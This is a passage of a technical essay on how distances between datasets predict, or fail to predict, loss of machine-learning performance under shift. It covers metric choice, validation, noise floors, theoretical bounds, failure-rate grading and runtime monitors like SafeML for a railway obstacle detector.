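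Risse and colleagues also give a case in which the ranking can change although each curve keeps its shape. For linear classifiers, switching from one of these pixel distances to another can stretch each curve by a different factor, so one curve may overtake another. The same can happen with distances measured inside the tested network, since every network has its own scale.

Rankings also change with more natural alterations. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add 14 kinds of change, including fog, snow and a painted style, at five strengths. They tested more than 40 classifiers and found that the ranking depended on both the kind of change and its strength. With the painted style, for example, a standard vision transformer did better than the other networks in the comparison at low strength and worse at high strength.

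The strength in these tests is a setting of the generator, and equal settings may not mean equally severe weather. A different classifier trained on real photographs stayed about 95% accurate in generated rain, snow and fog up to a setting of 1.5, and at higher settings fog reduced its accuracy the most. If the scale were visibility in metres, snow might rank as more harmful than fog.

### The same area hidden in two ways

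An earlier experiment closely resembles the fog-and-night example. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) took 1,000 random images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and degraded them in ten ways at ten levels each. The ten were three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, darkening, brightening, one large occlusion and many small ones. Lohn then tested five networks, without retraining, on the degraded images. Two VGG networks were fairly stable when the brightness changed, while Inception and Xception were fairly stable under noise. A metric that put noisy images closer to the originals than dark ones would therefore tend to favour Inception over VGG.

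Comparing the two kinds of occlusion directly tests one plausible distance, the share of the image that is hidden. The large occlusion was a square of up to 150 pixels per side. Lohn chose the number of small occlusions so that they hid about the same share of the image on average. All five networks lost more accuracy with the small occlusions.

The curves also had different shapes. With the single square, accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster, while with the small occlusions it fell steadily and then levelled off. Part of the difference arises because the axis shows the square's side length rather than its area. At half the maximum side length, the square hides a quarter of the maximum area. Plotting both curves against area would stretch the axis and change their shapes, but the small occlusions would still reduce accuracy more at each level.

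A wet leaf on a railway camera's lens and falling snow could hide the same share of the image. A metric based only on hidden area would give both the same distance, although snow may do far more harm to performance. In that case, a tester who used leaves to set the limit on hidden area would set it too high for snow. It would be safer to plot performance against hidden area separately for leaves and snow, or to record the size of the hidden patches as a second factor.

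The order may be different for small objects. Lohn's example photograph shows a dog that fills the frame, and Lohn points out that an occlusion could hide a smaller dog completely. A leaf that covers a fifth of the frame might completely hide a distant person in about a fifth of the images and leave them in full view in most of the others. Snow might hide part of the person in every image. Which is worse depends on how much of a person must be visible for the detector to work.

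The five networks are also dated, with designs from 2014–2016. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) tested newer models trained on images paired with text. Those built as transformers, which relate all parts of an image to each other from the start, did substantially better under scattered occlusions. One model was also more robust than another with the same architecture and input size, mainly because its developers had used better data and altered the training images in more varied ways. The gap that Lohn measured may therefore be smaller or absent in a current model, so a tester would have to measure it again.

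The colour of an occlusion also matters, along with its area and patch size. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026), most transformers did worst when the occlusions had the colours of the scene, although the effect was fairly small. Covering patches of the training images with random colours improved results on such camouflaged occlusions by 4.13%, compared with 0.73% for black patches. A leaf in the colours of the embankment could therefore be a harder test than a black square of the same size.

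### Different purposes favour different metrics

Labelling is expensive, so testers also use metrics to decide which images to label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, compared 15 ways of choosing, including random choice, for three purposes: finding errors, estimating accuracy, and selecting data for retraining. Their 30 settings covered 13 networks and four kinds of data (handwritten digits, road images for steering, Android apps and film reviews). In more than half the settings, they mixed the original data with an equal amount of shifted data. The shifts were corruptions, deliberate attacks, later data, data from another source, and a different mix of labels.

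Each method chose 50, 100, 150 and 200 items, or 125 on average. The table shows the average results for classification, with the last two columns in percentage points.

| What the method selects | Errors found | Error in estimated accuracy | Gain from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items with the highest distance-based surprise | 105 | 73.1 | −0.3 |
| Items with the most uncertain class scores | 59 | 35.9 | 3.6 |
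| A set with high geometric diversity | 16 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Items that cover the widest range of neuron activity | 14 | 6.7 | 4.4 |

Of the 15 selection methods, surprise was the best at finding errors and the worst at estimating accuracy, because it picks items that the network probably gets wrong and that don't represent the rest. For example, one network read 98.7% of the digits correctly. The surprising digits contained about 60 errors on average, compared with one in a random selection. But the accuracy estimated from the surprising digits was off by 50.6 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for the random ones.

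Random choice gave the best estimates overall, with an average error of 2.0 points in classification. It beat all four methods designed for estimating accuracy, one of which was off by 22.7 points. The two methods designed for retraining also did worse at it than some of the others. A metric's stated purpose is therefore weak evidence that it serves that purpose.

Zhang and colleagues succeeded in finding errors by picking the most surprising items. Aghababaeyan and colleagues instead measured surprise coverage, which counts the different levels of surprise in a test set, and found that it did not indicate the number of faults. These results seem to contradict each other, but they come from different uses of the same underlying distance, and whether that distance looks useful depends on how the tester uses it.

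The kind of shift mattered much less than the purpose, as the methods ranked largely the same from one shift to another. The kind of task mattered more, because this type of surprise requires classes. It therefore does not work for steering angles, where a method based on neuron activity found the most errors. A railway detector outputs positions as well as classes, so the table may not apply to it directly. The study is also only indirect evidence about robustness curves, because these methods pick single items from a pool and don't measure how far apart two datasets are.

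### Reliable in one respect

In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) tested whether models that do well on one measure of robustness also do well on others. They used more than 500 models that recognised animal species, cancer in medical images, or land use in satellite images. They measured each model's accuracy on data like its training data and on shifted data, its resistance to attacks, how well its confidence matched its accuracy, and its ability to flag unfamiliar inputs.

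CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that funded the work, reports that almost all changes in training improved only one of the five measures. For example, adding slightly edited copies of the training images affected accuracy on shifted data but did not clearly improve confidence estimates or the flagging of unfamiliar inputs. The main exception was pre-training on other images, which raised a combined score by more than 10%, mostly by improving robustness, but slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary data.

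The five measures are independent, so the railway tester should not infer from a good curve for fog that the detector will also report low confidence when fog hides the track. The measures describe different abilities, though, so their independence does not show that two distances between datasets would rank models differently.

### Choices that can mislead

Testers can choose a misleading metric by accident, and developers who want a model to pass can choose one on purpose. A model looks most robust under a metric that places the conditions in which it fails as far away as possible, which for model A means placing night farther away than fog.

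Testers who choose the metric after seeing the results can easily change the verdict. Risse and colleagues point out that anyone free to pick the limit on the size of a change can make either of two classifiers look much better, provided their robustness curves cross. The same goes for picking the metric. If ten metrics were each equally likely to favour either of two models, independently of one another, the chance that at least one favoured a given model would be 99.9%. Real metrics partly measure the same things, so the true chance is lower. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), six distances gave values of different sizes but were consistent in how they ranked roles by how much each changed a language model's answers. Some agreement was likely, because three of the six were versions of the same distance.

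Testers can prevent this by writing down the metric before the test. If they have to make a choice later, they can try several options and report how the results change. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) varies the number of neighbours in its measure, which by default averages the distances to an image's five nearest neighbours of each type. The ranking of the models stayed nearly the same for any number from 1 to 20.

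The weights in an average can decide which model passes, and the average can hide a failure on one measure. Suppose fog makes up a share w of the difficult test images and night makes up the rest. Model A scores 90% on fog and 60% on night, so its average is 60 + 30w per cent. It meets the 80% requirement if at least two thirds of the images show fog, while model B meets it if at least two thirds show night. Corso and colleagues combine five scores between 0 and 1 in an unweighted average. A model with 0.9 on four measures and 0.1 on the fifth gets 0.74, the same as a model with 0.74 on all five. Dünkel and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy at each strength of a change instead of a single combined figure.

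Changing the encoder can greatly affect the result, but the change is easy to miss because the name of the metric stays the same. When Zhang and colleagues grouped the errors of film-review classifiers by similarity, the quality of the groups, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.92 with one language encoder and 0.11 with another, although every other step was the same. An image encoder could similarly separate night sharply from day but barely separate fog from clear weather. A developer who tries several encoders and reports results from only one should therefore name the others too.

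When a measure is asymmetric, a report that gives only one direction can omit the more important one. The earlier examples with the Kullback-Leibler divergence showed that the other direction can reverse the order of two test sets or reveal a missing condition. For the railway system, the divergence of the training data from the intended use is only 0.26, and an operator who sees only that number cannot tell that the developer never trained the system on rain.

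## Checking whether a distance predicts loss of performance

A tester can settle some of these choices by experiment. A distance meant to stand in for a loss of performance should be larger for the test sets on which the detector does worse. The tester needs labelled images to check this, but can then apply the distance to unlabelled ones, such as the first recordings from a new line, on which nobody can yet measure the detection rate.

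### The validation procedure

The tester first writes down the metric and all its settings, including the encoder and the number of images per set. The tester then collects labelled test sets with known shifts from several families, such as fog, darkness, dirt on the lens and a new camera, each at several strengths. Real recordings are the most convincing, but altered copies of ordinary test images take far less work because the labels carry over. *CAME* (2023), which is about estimating accuracy without labels, describes a method that works this way. The tester synthesises many test sets, calculates each one's Fréchet distance from the training set, and fits a regression that predicts the model's performance from the distance.

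For each shifted set, the tester measures its distance from the training images and calculates the loss, which is the detection rate on the ordinary test set minus the rate on the shifted one. The tester then fits a line or curve to some of the families and uses it to predict the losses in a family left out of the fit. The table gives an invented example with four fog densities and four colour settings of a new camera.

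| Family | Embedding distance | Change in mean brightness | Loss in detection rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 8, 12, 16 | 5, 15, 30, 50 |
| New camera | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 1, 2 |

The embedding distance has a correlation of 0.99 with the loss in fog and 0.95 with the loss from the new camera, where 1 would mean that the data lie exactly on a rising line. Across all eight sets, the correlation is −0.13. A line fitted to the fog sets predicts a loss of 107.5 points at the last camera setting, but the actual loss is 2 points.

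The tester should compare the metric with simple baselines on the same left-out family. In the example, a line fitted to the embedding distances in fog mispredicts the loss for the new camera by 62 points on average. Assuming that every camera setting lowers performance by as much as the average fog set gives an error of 24 points, and a line based on brightness gives an error of 8. Brightness does well here only because the new camera barely changes it, and it might do badly on a family such as dirt on the lens. But a metric that needs a neural network and thousands of images should at least predict the loss better than brightness, which any image editor can calculate.

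### The distance that arises by chance

Before fitting anything, the tester has to know which distances are too small to be evidence that two datasets differ. To find this noise floor, the tester shuffles one dataset, splits it in two, calculates the distance between the parts, and repeats this, say, 1,000 times. The distance that only 5% of the splits exceed is a reasonable floor. A distance above it is evidence of a difference, but the difference may not affect the detector's performance.

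The parts must have the same sizes as the datasets the tester wants to compare. The Hellinger distance shows how much this matters. For two datasets with shares pᵢ and qᵢ in bin i, it is

H(P, Q) = √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²),

and it runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. Suppose a very large training set has equal shares of images in ten brightness bins, and the tester compares it with a fresh sample from the same source. The distance is typically about 0.45 if the sample has 10 images, 0.11 if it has 100, and 0.03 if it has 1,000. Marian, Kang and Buddery (2026), in *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?*, kept sample size from distorting their comparison of synthetic training images. For each dataset, they drew real and synthetic subsets of a fixed size and averaged the distance over repeated draws.

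With video, the tester should split the data by journey, not by frame. Suppose there are 1,000 frames, 50 from each of 20 journeys, and their brightness has a standard deviation of 40 on a scale from 0 to 255. If the tester shuffles the frames, the mean brightness of the two halves will differ by less than 5 in 95% of splits. But frames from one journey share the same weather and time of day. If the journey means have a standard deviation of 30 and the tester assigns whole journeys to each half, the 95% limit rises to about 26. A new recording whose mean brightness differs from that of the training data by 15 would therefore look like a clear shift if the tester had split by frame, but like an ordinary journey if the tester had split by journey.

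The losses have a noise floor as well. With 500 obstacles in each set and a detection rate of about 90%, the measured rates for two equally difficult sets can easily differ by 3 or 4 points. A tester who includes many mild shifts will therefore get a cloud of points near the origin where no metric could predict the loss.

### Experiments with images

In *Evaluating the Robustness of ML Models to Out-of-Distribution Data Through Similarity Analysis*, Lindén, Forsberg and colleagues (2023) express FID and KID relative to a baseline dataset from the training distribution to estimate how much accuracy a model will lose on other data. They found that these relative distances correlate with the drop in average precision, a score that is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

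Dividing the FID for new classes by the FID for random splits gives 10.8 for the bird dataset of Milbich and colleagues and 3.7 for their car dataset. Division works less well for KID, which averages zero for random splits, because dividing by a number near zero gives erratic results. With either metric, the tester still needs labelled sets to find out how many points of average precision a particular detector loses at a given relative distance.

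The same distances predicted performance poorly in other experiments with images. *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (2023) tests a classifier on CIFAR-10-C, a collection of small everyday photographs with many kinds of artificial corruption, and compares accuracy on each corrupted set with the Fréchet distance and MMD, both calculated on embeddings. Between two of the sets, the distance rose by less than 1%, from 87.63 to 88.35, while accuracy fell from 66.5% to 47.7%. This is likely because some corruptions change features the classifier relies on, while others change features it ignores.

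Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, also concluded that neither distance reliably estimates performance under shift. They got better estimates from the difference of confidences, which is how far the classifier's average confidence falls from the original data to the new data. On several realistic and difficult datasets, this reduced the estimation error by more than 46% compared with other methods.

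Average confidence needs no labels and is quick to calculate, so it is a harder baseline to beat than brightness. But it leaves out any object a railway detector misses, because a detector gives a confidence only for the objects it reports, whereas a classifier gives one for every image. If fog hides a person completely, the detector gives no score for that person, so the miss doesn't lower the average.

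The most detailed of these image experiments is in *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift*. Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues (2024) used images from an underwater camera in a Swiss lake. They had 29,499 labelled images of 35 classes for training and ordinary testing, and they labelled up to 1,000 more from each of ten randomly chosen days. The camera, depth and place stayed the same, but a small network that was 92% accurate on the ordinary test set was only 77% accurate on the other days.

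Blur and cropping did not explain the loss, because the new images were no more blurred or cropped than the old ones. Chen and colleagues also tested whether the new mix of species was responsible. They took the share of each class that the network had recognised in the ordinary test and averaged these shares, weighted by the new mix. The actual accuracy was systematically lower than the result, so most of the loss came from changes in how members of the same class looked. A railway tester can do the same calculation for any labelled set to separate the effect of a label shift from that of a change in the images.

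They then described each image by 67 properties, such as size, shape and colour, and calculated the Hellinger distance between the training images and each day's images, class by class. The F1 score dropped more on days when the distance was greater. This score combines the share of a class that the network finds with the share of its answers for that class that are correct. The link with accuracy was weaker. None of the 67 properties stood out as the cause.

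Calculating a distance for each class requires labels, and anyone who has labels can measure the accuracy directly. The distance is useful when there are no labels. For that case, Chen and colleagues compared all of a day's images with all the training images. They first say this worked reasonably well for the F1 score, but in an appendix they say that neither the F1 score nor the accuracy correlated well with the distance. As a rough guide, they suggest that the F1 score would drop by about 10% on an unlabelled dataset at a distance of 0.12.

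Sample size may explain part of the stronger result. A class with few images on a given day tends to have a large Hellinger distance by chance, and Chen and colleagues note that F1 scores also tend to be too low when a class is rare. Together, these effects can make larger distances appear to go with lower scores. Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving out classes with fewer than ten images, but ten is still very few. They also chose the Hellinger distance because it fitted best of three measures. Their formula for one of the others, the "Wasserstein distance", adds up the differences bin by bin, ignoring how far apart the bins are. That makes it a multiple of the total variation distance, so the experiment doesn't show how well the real Wasserstein distance would have done.

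### The same procedure on wireless data

In the most thorough comparison of metrics, *Wireless Dataset Similarity*, Morais, Alikhani and colleagues (2026) simulated the radio signals between a base station and phones across a university campus. They divided the campus into 20 areas, trained a network for each area and tested it on every area, which gave a 20-by-20 table of performance losses. They then calculated the distance between each pair of areas' datasets and correlated the distances with the losses.

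Their main task was compression, in which a network reduces a description of the radio channel to 32 numbers and reconstructs the original from them. They also trained networks to choose the best of 32 antenna beams and to tell whether a phone has a direct line of sight to the base station. They calculated many of the distances on embeddings from UMAP, an algorithm that links each item to its nearest neighbours and then looks for a layout, here in two dimensions, that preserves those links.

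| Distance | Compression | Choice of beam | Line of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, raw data | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| MMD with Gaussian kernel, raw data | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| Wasserstein, UMAP | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Dataset classifier, UMAP | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Wasserstein with labels, UMAP | not applicable | 0.80 | 0.75 |

For compression, the representation mattered at least as much as the formula. The distance between the mean embeddings, one of the simplest formulas, had a correlation of 0.34 on the raw data and 0.86 with UMAP. The highest correlation, 0.94, came from an embedding by a network much like the ones under test. In an earlier version of the work, *A Dataset Similarity Evaluation Framework for Wireless Communications and Sensing*, Morais, Alikhani and colleagues (2024) call this result unsurprising and the approach impractical, because it requires training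 a network on data from all the areas.

MMD did poorly at predicting loss of performance, although Xu and colleagues had recommended it for telling real photographs from artificial ones. An unsuitable kernel width may be the cause, but the two tasks also differ. A measure can be very good at detecting that two datasets differ and still be of no use for predicting how much performance a model will lose.

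These results carry over to images only in part. They show that the procedure is workable and that one metric can do well for one task and badly for another on identical data, which could just as easily happen with images. But the data are simulated, all come from one campus, and contain nothing like a small person in a large scene, so they don't establish that UMAP and the Wasserstein distance would work for a railway camera. Compression also favours distances between inputs, because the network has to reproduce the entire input and nearly any change can reduce its performance, whereas an obstacle detector should ignore most of the picture. The line-of-sight task, with its yes-or-no answer, is closer to obstacle detection, and there the Wasserstein distance with UMAP had a correlation of only 0.45.

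UMAP also has a practical drawback. Morais and colleagues point out that all the datasets must go through it together, because separate runs produce maps that can't be compared. A tester who adds recordings from a new line would have to make a new map, which changes the old distances, and then refit the relation between distance and loss.

### What theory guarantees

Theory explains why no distance between unlabelled datasets can replace this kind of check. The best-known result is a bound by Ben-David and colleagues, from a line of work that began with *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006). For a model h that answers yes or no,

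ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_S(h) is the model's error rate on the source, the data it was trained for, and ε_T(h) is its error rate on the target, the data people want to use it on. The distance d(S, T) depends on the kind of model. Any two models of that kind disagree on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images, and d is twice the largest difference between those two fractions across all pairs. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that a single model of that kind can achieve.

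To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong about a target image, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most ½ d(S, T). Whenever they disagree on a source image, at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these three inequalities gives the result.

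A tester can estimate the source error from labelled source data and the distance from unlabelled images, but λ depends on the target labels. In the earlier example, two railways have the same images but different rules for crates. If one image in ten shows a crate that only the second railway counts as an obstacle, a detector that makes no errors on the first railway is wrong about 10% of the images on the second. The source error and the distance are both zero, so λ accounts for the whole error. Fog that hides people completely also increases λ, because no model can find them.

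The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Half of d is never more than the total variation distance, which is 0.30 between the training data and the intended use in the first railway table. If only missed obstacles count as errors, the source error is 1.2%, so the bound is 31% even if λ is zero, compared with an actual error of 3.3%.

FID and MMD do not appear in the bound. The practical measure closest to d is the accuracy of a classifier that tells the datasets apart. For compression in the wireless experiment, this accuracy was the best of 16 distances computed on the raw data, with a correlation of 0.64, but the Wasserstein distance with UMAP did better.

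### How a high correlation can mislead

Many validation experiments use too few datasets. If a tester finds a correlation of 0.85 with five independent test sets, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.99. With ten sets it runs from 0.47 to 0.96, and with 20 from 0.65 to 0.94. Test sets made by adding five densities of fog to the same photographs count as fewer than five independent sets.

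The wireless experiment has 400 pairs of areas, but they come from only 20 areas, so they are much weaker evidence than 400 independent points would be. The correlation also includes the 20 pairs of each area with itself, which raises it somewhat because their loss and Wasserstein distance are both zero by definition. Morais and colleagues tried 84 combinations of distance and representation for compression, so the best results are probably partly due to luck. Recalculating the correlation on areas from another campus would show how much luck contributed.

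A distance can correlate with performance because a third quantity affects both. Marian and colleagues trained YOLOv11, a widely used object detector, on real images of traffic signs, pedestrians or potted plants with synthetic images added. The synthetic images came from six generators, in seven amounts from 10% to 150% of the real training set. The researchers tested whether measures such as FID, calculated before training, predicted the detector's score on real test images. Often they did not, and many of the correlations the researchers found became weaker when they controlled for the amount of synthetic data. The experiment is only indirect evidence for testers, because it varies the training data and keeps the test data fixed. But the same problem could occur on a railway if the recordings with the thickest fog were also the darkest. The tester could then attribute losses caused by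 darkness to the fog that the metric measures, unless some of the test sets had thick fog in full daylight.

A relation between distance and performance that holds for one model may also fail for another. Chen and colleagues built a more robust plankton classifier by combining several networks and using better training methods. Its performance still fell as the Hellinger distance grew, but less steeply than the first network's, so a tester using the first network's slope would have overestimated the losses.

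Comparing models under a single shift gives more regular results. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, evaluated more than 100,000 models on 60 shifts in images and text. Small changes in the data caused large drops in performance, but for many shifts, a model's performance on the new data was close to a linear function of its performance on the original benchmark. If that held for fog on the railway, a tester who had measured several older detectors in fog could estimate a new detector's loss from its ordinary test score, without calculating any distance. The tester would need a separate line for each shift, though, and the line for fog could not be used to predict the effect of a new camera.

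## From distances to a failure estimate and limits of use

The tester can use a distance that has passed these checks to tell roughly how much worse the detector gets as conditions move away from those in training. But the railway operator wants to know how often the detector will miss an obstacle on the line, and when to stop relying on it.

### Grading the conditions

Engineers who certify critical systems usually work with safety integrity levels, which are classes of tolerable failure rate. Lohn compares these levels across several industries. IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems in any industry, has four levels. For systems used only occasionally, they range from about one failure in 10 uses to one in 10,000. The levels in aviation range from one failure in a thousand hours to one in a billion.

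Lohn suggests that AI may need another set of levels for use outside the training distribution. The certifier would divide the conditions into grades by their distance from the training data, estimate how often each grade will occur, and set an acceptable failure rate for each. The tester would then measure the failure rate in each grade, using artificial images where real ones are scarce.

Lohn's example has five grades: in-distribution, near-distribution, somewhat out-of-distribution, far, and very far. Lohn mentions numerical distances such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, but thinks that verbal grades may be all a certifier can manage. The car industry already uses verbal grades. Under its standard ISO 26262, carmakers rate how severe a hazard is, how likely it is and how easily a driver can control it, in terms such as "low probability" and "difficult to control", and the combination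 of ratings determines the safety level.

Two testers may disagree about whether drizzle at dusk is "near" or "somewhat" out-of-distribution. A distance that predicts loss of performance can settle such cases if the tester draws the boundaries at predicted losses of, say, 5, 15 and 40 points. The distance at each boundary may differ between families of shift. In the invented example of the previous section, an embedding distance of 4 meant a loss of 50 points in fog but only 1 point with the new camera.

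Someone also has to decide which failure rates are acceptable. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, suggest borrowing principles from existing regulation, such as requiring the new system to be at least as safe overall as the conventional system or person it replaces. Train drivers also see badly in night fog, so this principle might allow a higher failure rate there than in clear daylight.

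### Adding up the failures

As with overall accuracy, the tester multiplies each grade's failure rate by its share of cases and adds up the results. The table shows this calculation for four grades, using invented figures. A case is an encounter with an obstacle, and a failure is a missed obstacle. The two estimates differ only in how often the farthest grade occurs.

| Grade | Failure rate | Share, first estimate | Adds to total | Share, second estimate | Adds to total |
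|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 1% | 90% | 0.90% | 88.1% | 0.88% |
| Near | 3% | 8% | 0.24% | 8% | 0.24% |
| Far | 10% | 1.9% | 0.19% | 1.9% | 0.19% |
| Very far | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 2% | 1.00% |
| Total | | 100% | 1.38% | 100% | 2.31% |

If the operator accepts at most 2%, the system passes on the first estimate and fails on the second, although the detector, test images and distances are the same. The verdict changes once the farthest grade makes up about 1.4% of cases. The tester cannot determine from any distance between datasets whether the true share is above or below that, so the verdict depends on knowledge of the line.

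The share of a rare grade is hard to estimate. If 2% of journeys take place in the farthest grade, a random sample of 100 journeys has a 13% chance of containing none of them. Ruling out a share of 2% with 95% confidence takes about 150 journeys with none in that grade, and the journeys must cover all seasons.

Errors in the measured failure rates matter less here than uncertainty about the farthest grade's share of cases. With 1,000 test obstacles in the first grade, the sampling error of its failure rate adds about 0.28 points of uncertainty to the total. With only 100 obstacles in the farthest grade, it adds 0.10 points, even if that grade makes up 2% of cases. Switching between the two estimates of that grade's share changes the total by 0.93 points.

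The same sum works with much finer divisions. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides the possible inputs into small cells, estimates how robust the classifier is in each, and weights the results by the operational profile (how likely different inputs are in use). This gives a probability of error per input, with a confidence level. Dong and colleagues say that testing with an operational profile is established practice for conventional software, but in 2021 they knew of only two recent works that explicitly did it for machine learning.

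Like Wiesbrock's groups, each grade needs its own limit. If the detector missed every obstacle in the farthest grade, the total in the first estimate would rise only from 1.38% to 1.43%.

What counts as one case also matters. Lohn calculates that a system processing ten images per second would need an accuracy of 99.999997%, or one error in about 36 million images, to reach even the lowest level in aviation. This calculation treats every misread image as a failure of the system. A train's camera takes many images of a person as the train approaches. Missing the person in one image may do no harm, but thick fog can hide the person in all of them. The tester should therefore count encounters with obstacles instead of images.

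Testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) considers a limit of one failure in a billion with 99% confidence. It recommends calculating the number of test cases in advance with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, but says little about how large that number is. Even if the system never failed in the test, the inequality would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ cases. An exact calculation for a test without failures gives 4.6 billion, still far more than any railway could stage.

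### Handing over control at a set distance

If the failure rate in the farthest grade is too high, the operator can stop using the system under those conditions. The system then needs a monitor that recognises them during operation and a safe way to hand over control.

Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, tried to find the distance beyond which a simulated car should return control to a human. They trained networks to steer from camera images, using recordings of a conventional controller driving around two circuits. They made the recorded images up to 120 steps darker or brighter, on a scale from 0 to 255, and compared the networks' steering with the controller's. The network they plotted could barely follow the controller at 80 steps brighter and was clearly no longer steering at 120. They treated changes of up to 40 steps in either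 direction as safe.

To turn this into a rule for the monitor, they drew 50 random pairs of images and shifted the brightness of the second image in each pair. They then compared the pair's brightness histograms using three measures: the overlap of the histograms, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the Bhattacharyya distance, −ln Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), which is closely related to the Hellinger distance. The table applies their thresholds to the 20 pairs whose results they print. Each pair appears once with the second image darkened and once with it brightened, giving 40 comparisons for each size of shift.

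| Measure | The network keeps control if the value is | Handovers at 40 steps ("safe") | Handovers at 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram overlap | above 0.40 | 15 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | below 0.60 | 17 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.30 or less | 22 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

Sikar and Garcez conclude that any of the three measures would be adequate and prefer the overlap because it is the quickest to calculate. All three detect every shift of 80 steps, and none rejects an unshifted image. But the measures would also take control away from the network in 38% to 55% of the comparisons that Sikar and Garcez consider safe, so the choice of measure noticeably affects how often a human has to step in.

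Many of these unnecessary handovers happen because the monitor compares one new image with one random training image. In one pair, darkening by 40 steps reduced the overlap to 0.26, while brightening by 40 steps left it at 0.72. In another pair, the figures were 0.70 and 0.33. The result depends on whether the training image was darker or brighter than the new one. Comparing each new image with many training images would reduce this effect.

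Sikar and Garcez call their experiment a toy example, and it provides little evidence about real driving. They chose the thresholds after looking at these same results, so the perfect score at 80 steps is not an independent test. They varied only brightness, which the three measures capture almost directly. The images were recorded in advance, so a steering mistake did not change the next image, and the experiment cannot show whether the car would have left the road.

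### SafeML and the number of samples

SafeML is a method for monitoring classifiers that compares groups of recent inputs with the training data. For each feature, such as brightness or one of the numbers in an embedding, it computes each dataset's empirical cumulative distribution function, a curve that gives the share of the data at or below each value. It can then compare the two curves using measures such as the Wasserstein distance or the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between them. If 30% of the training images and 70% of the recent ones have a brightness of 100 or less, and the gap is no larger at any other brightness, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is 0.4.

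The monitor stores the training curves for each class. During operation it collects inputs, which don't need labels, sorts them by the class the model assigns, and calculates the distances. If the distances are below a threshold, the system carries on. If they are slightly above it, the monitor can collect more data, and if they are far above it, the monitor can call an operator.

The original method did not specify how many inputs to collect or where to put the threshold. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, in *Keep your Distance*, propose a procedure for both. They choose the number of inputs using power analysis, which calculates how many samples a statistical test needs to detect a difference of a given size with a given probability. They tried the procedure on models that classify the driving style of a simulated car as safe, moderate or dangerous. The calculated sample size was at most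 91, which they raised to 120 as a margin. Collecting 120 samples takes 4 seconds at 30 samples per second.

A train at 100 km/h travels 111 metres in that time. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many samples, and so about 444 metres of travel. Like the noise floor calculation, this one also assumes that the samples are independent, but consecutive images from one train are not.

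To set the threshold, Farhad and colleagues first measured how far the misclassified test items were from the training data. They used that distance as the starting threshold and raised it in small steps, checking how many bad batches the monitor still caught and how many good ones it wrongly flagged. They found suitable thresholds for the moderate driving style with every distance measure except Kolmogorov-Smirnov, but the balance between correct and false alarms was much worse for the dangerous style.

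This was also an easy test. A batch counted as good if the model classified 80% of its items correctly and as bad only if it got every item wrong. An operator would surely want an alarm at 40% accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show whether the monitor would raise one. Farhad and colleagues also tried SafeML on traffic signs, where it separated right from wrong answers completely. Their network was 99.73% accurate, which gave too few errors for a test, so they left one type of sign out of its training. Most of the errors came from that sign, so the result mainly shows that SafeML can recognise an unfamiliar sign.

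*Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes setting the threshold as a challenge, although researchers have proposed automatic methods. One common solution is a significance test. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, calculate a Wasserstein distance for each of an image's red, green and blue values and flag the image if any of the three differs from the training data at the 1% level. Even if nothing has changed, this test raises an alarm for 1% to 3% of inputs. A railway monitor that ran it every 4 seconds would raise 9 to 27 false alarms an hour.

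Arshadizadeh and colleagues simulate a convoy of vehicles and use a Bayesian network, a model that combines uncertain evidence, to weigh the flag together with speed, spacing and sensor quality. The network then assigns one of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure", each with its own response. A railway could similarly slow the train at the first alarm and stop it only if the alarm persisted or a second sensor confirmed the problem.

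### Unfamiliar conditions and unsafe ones

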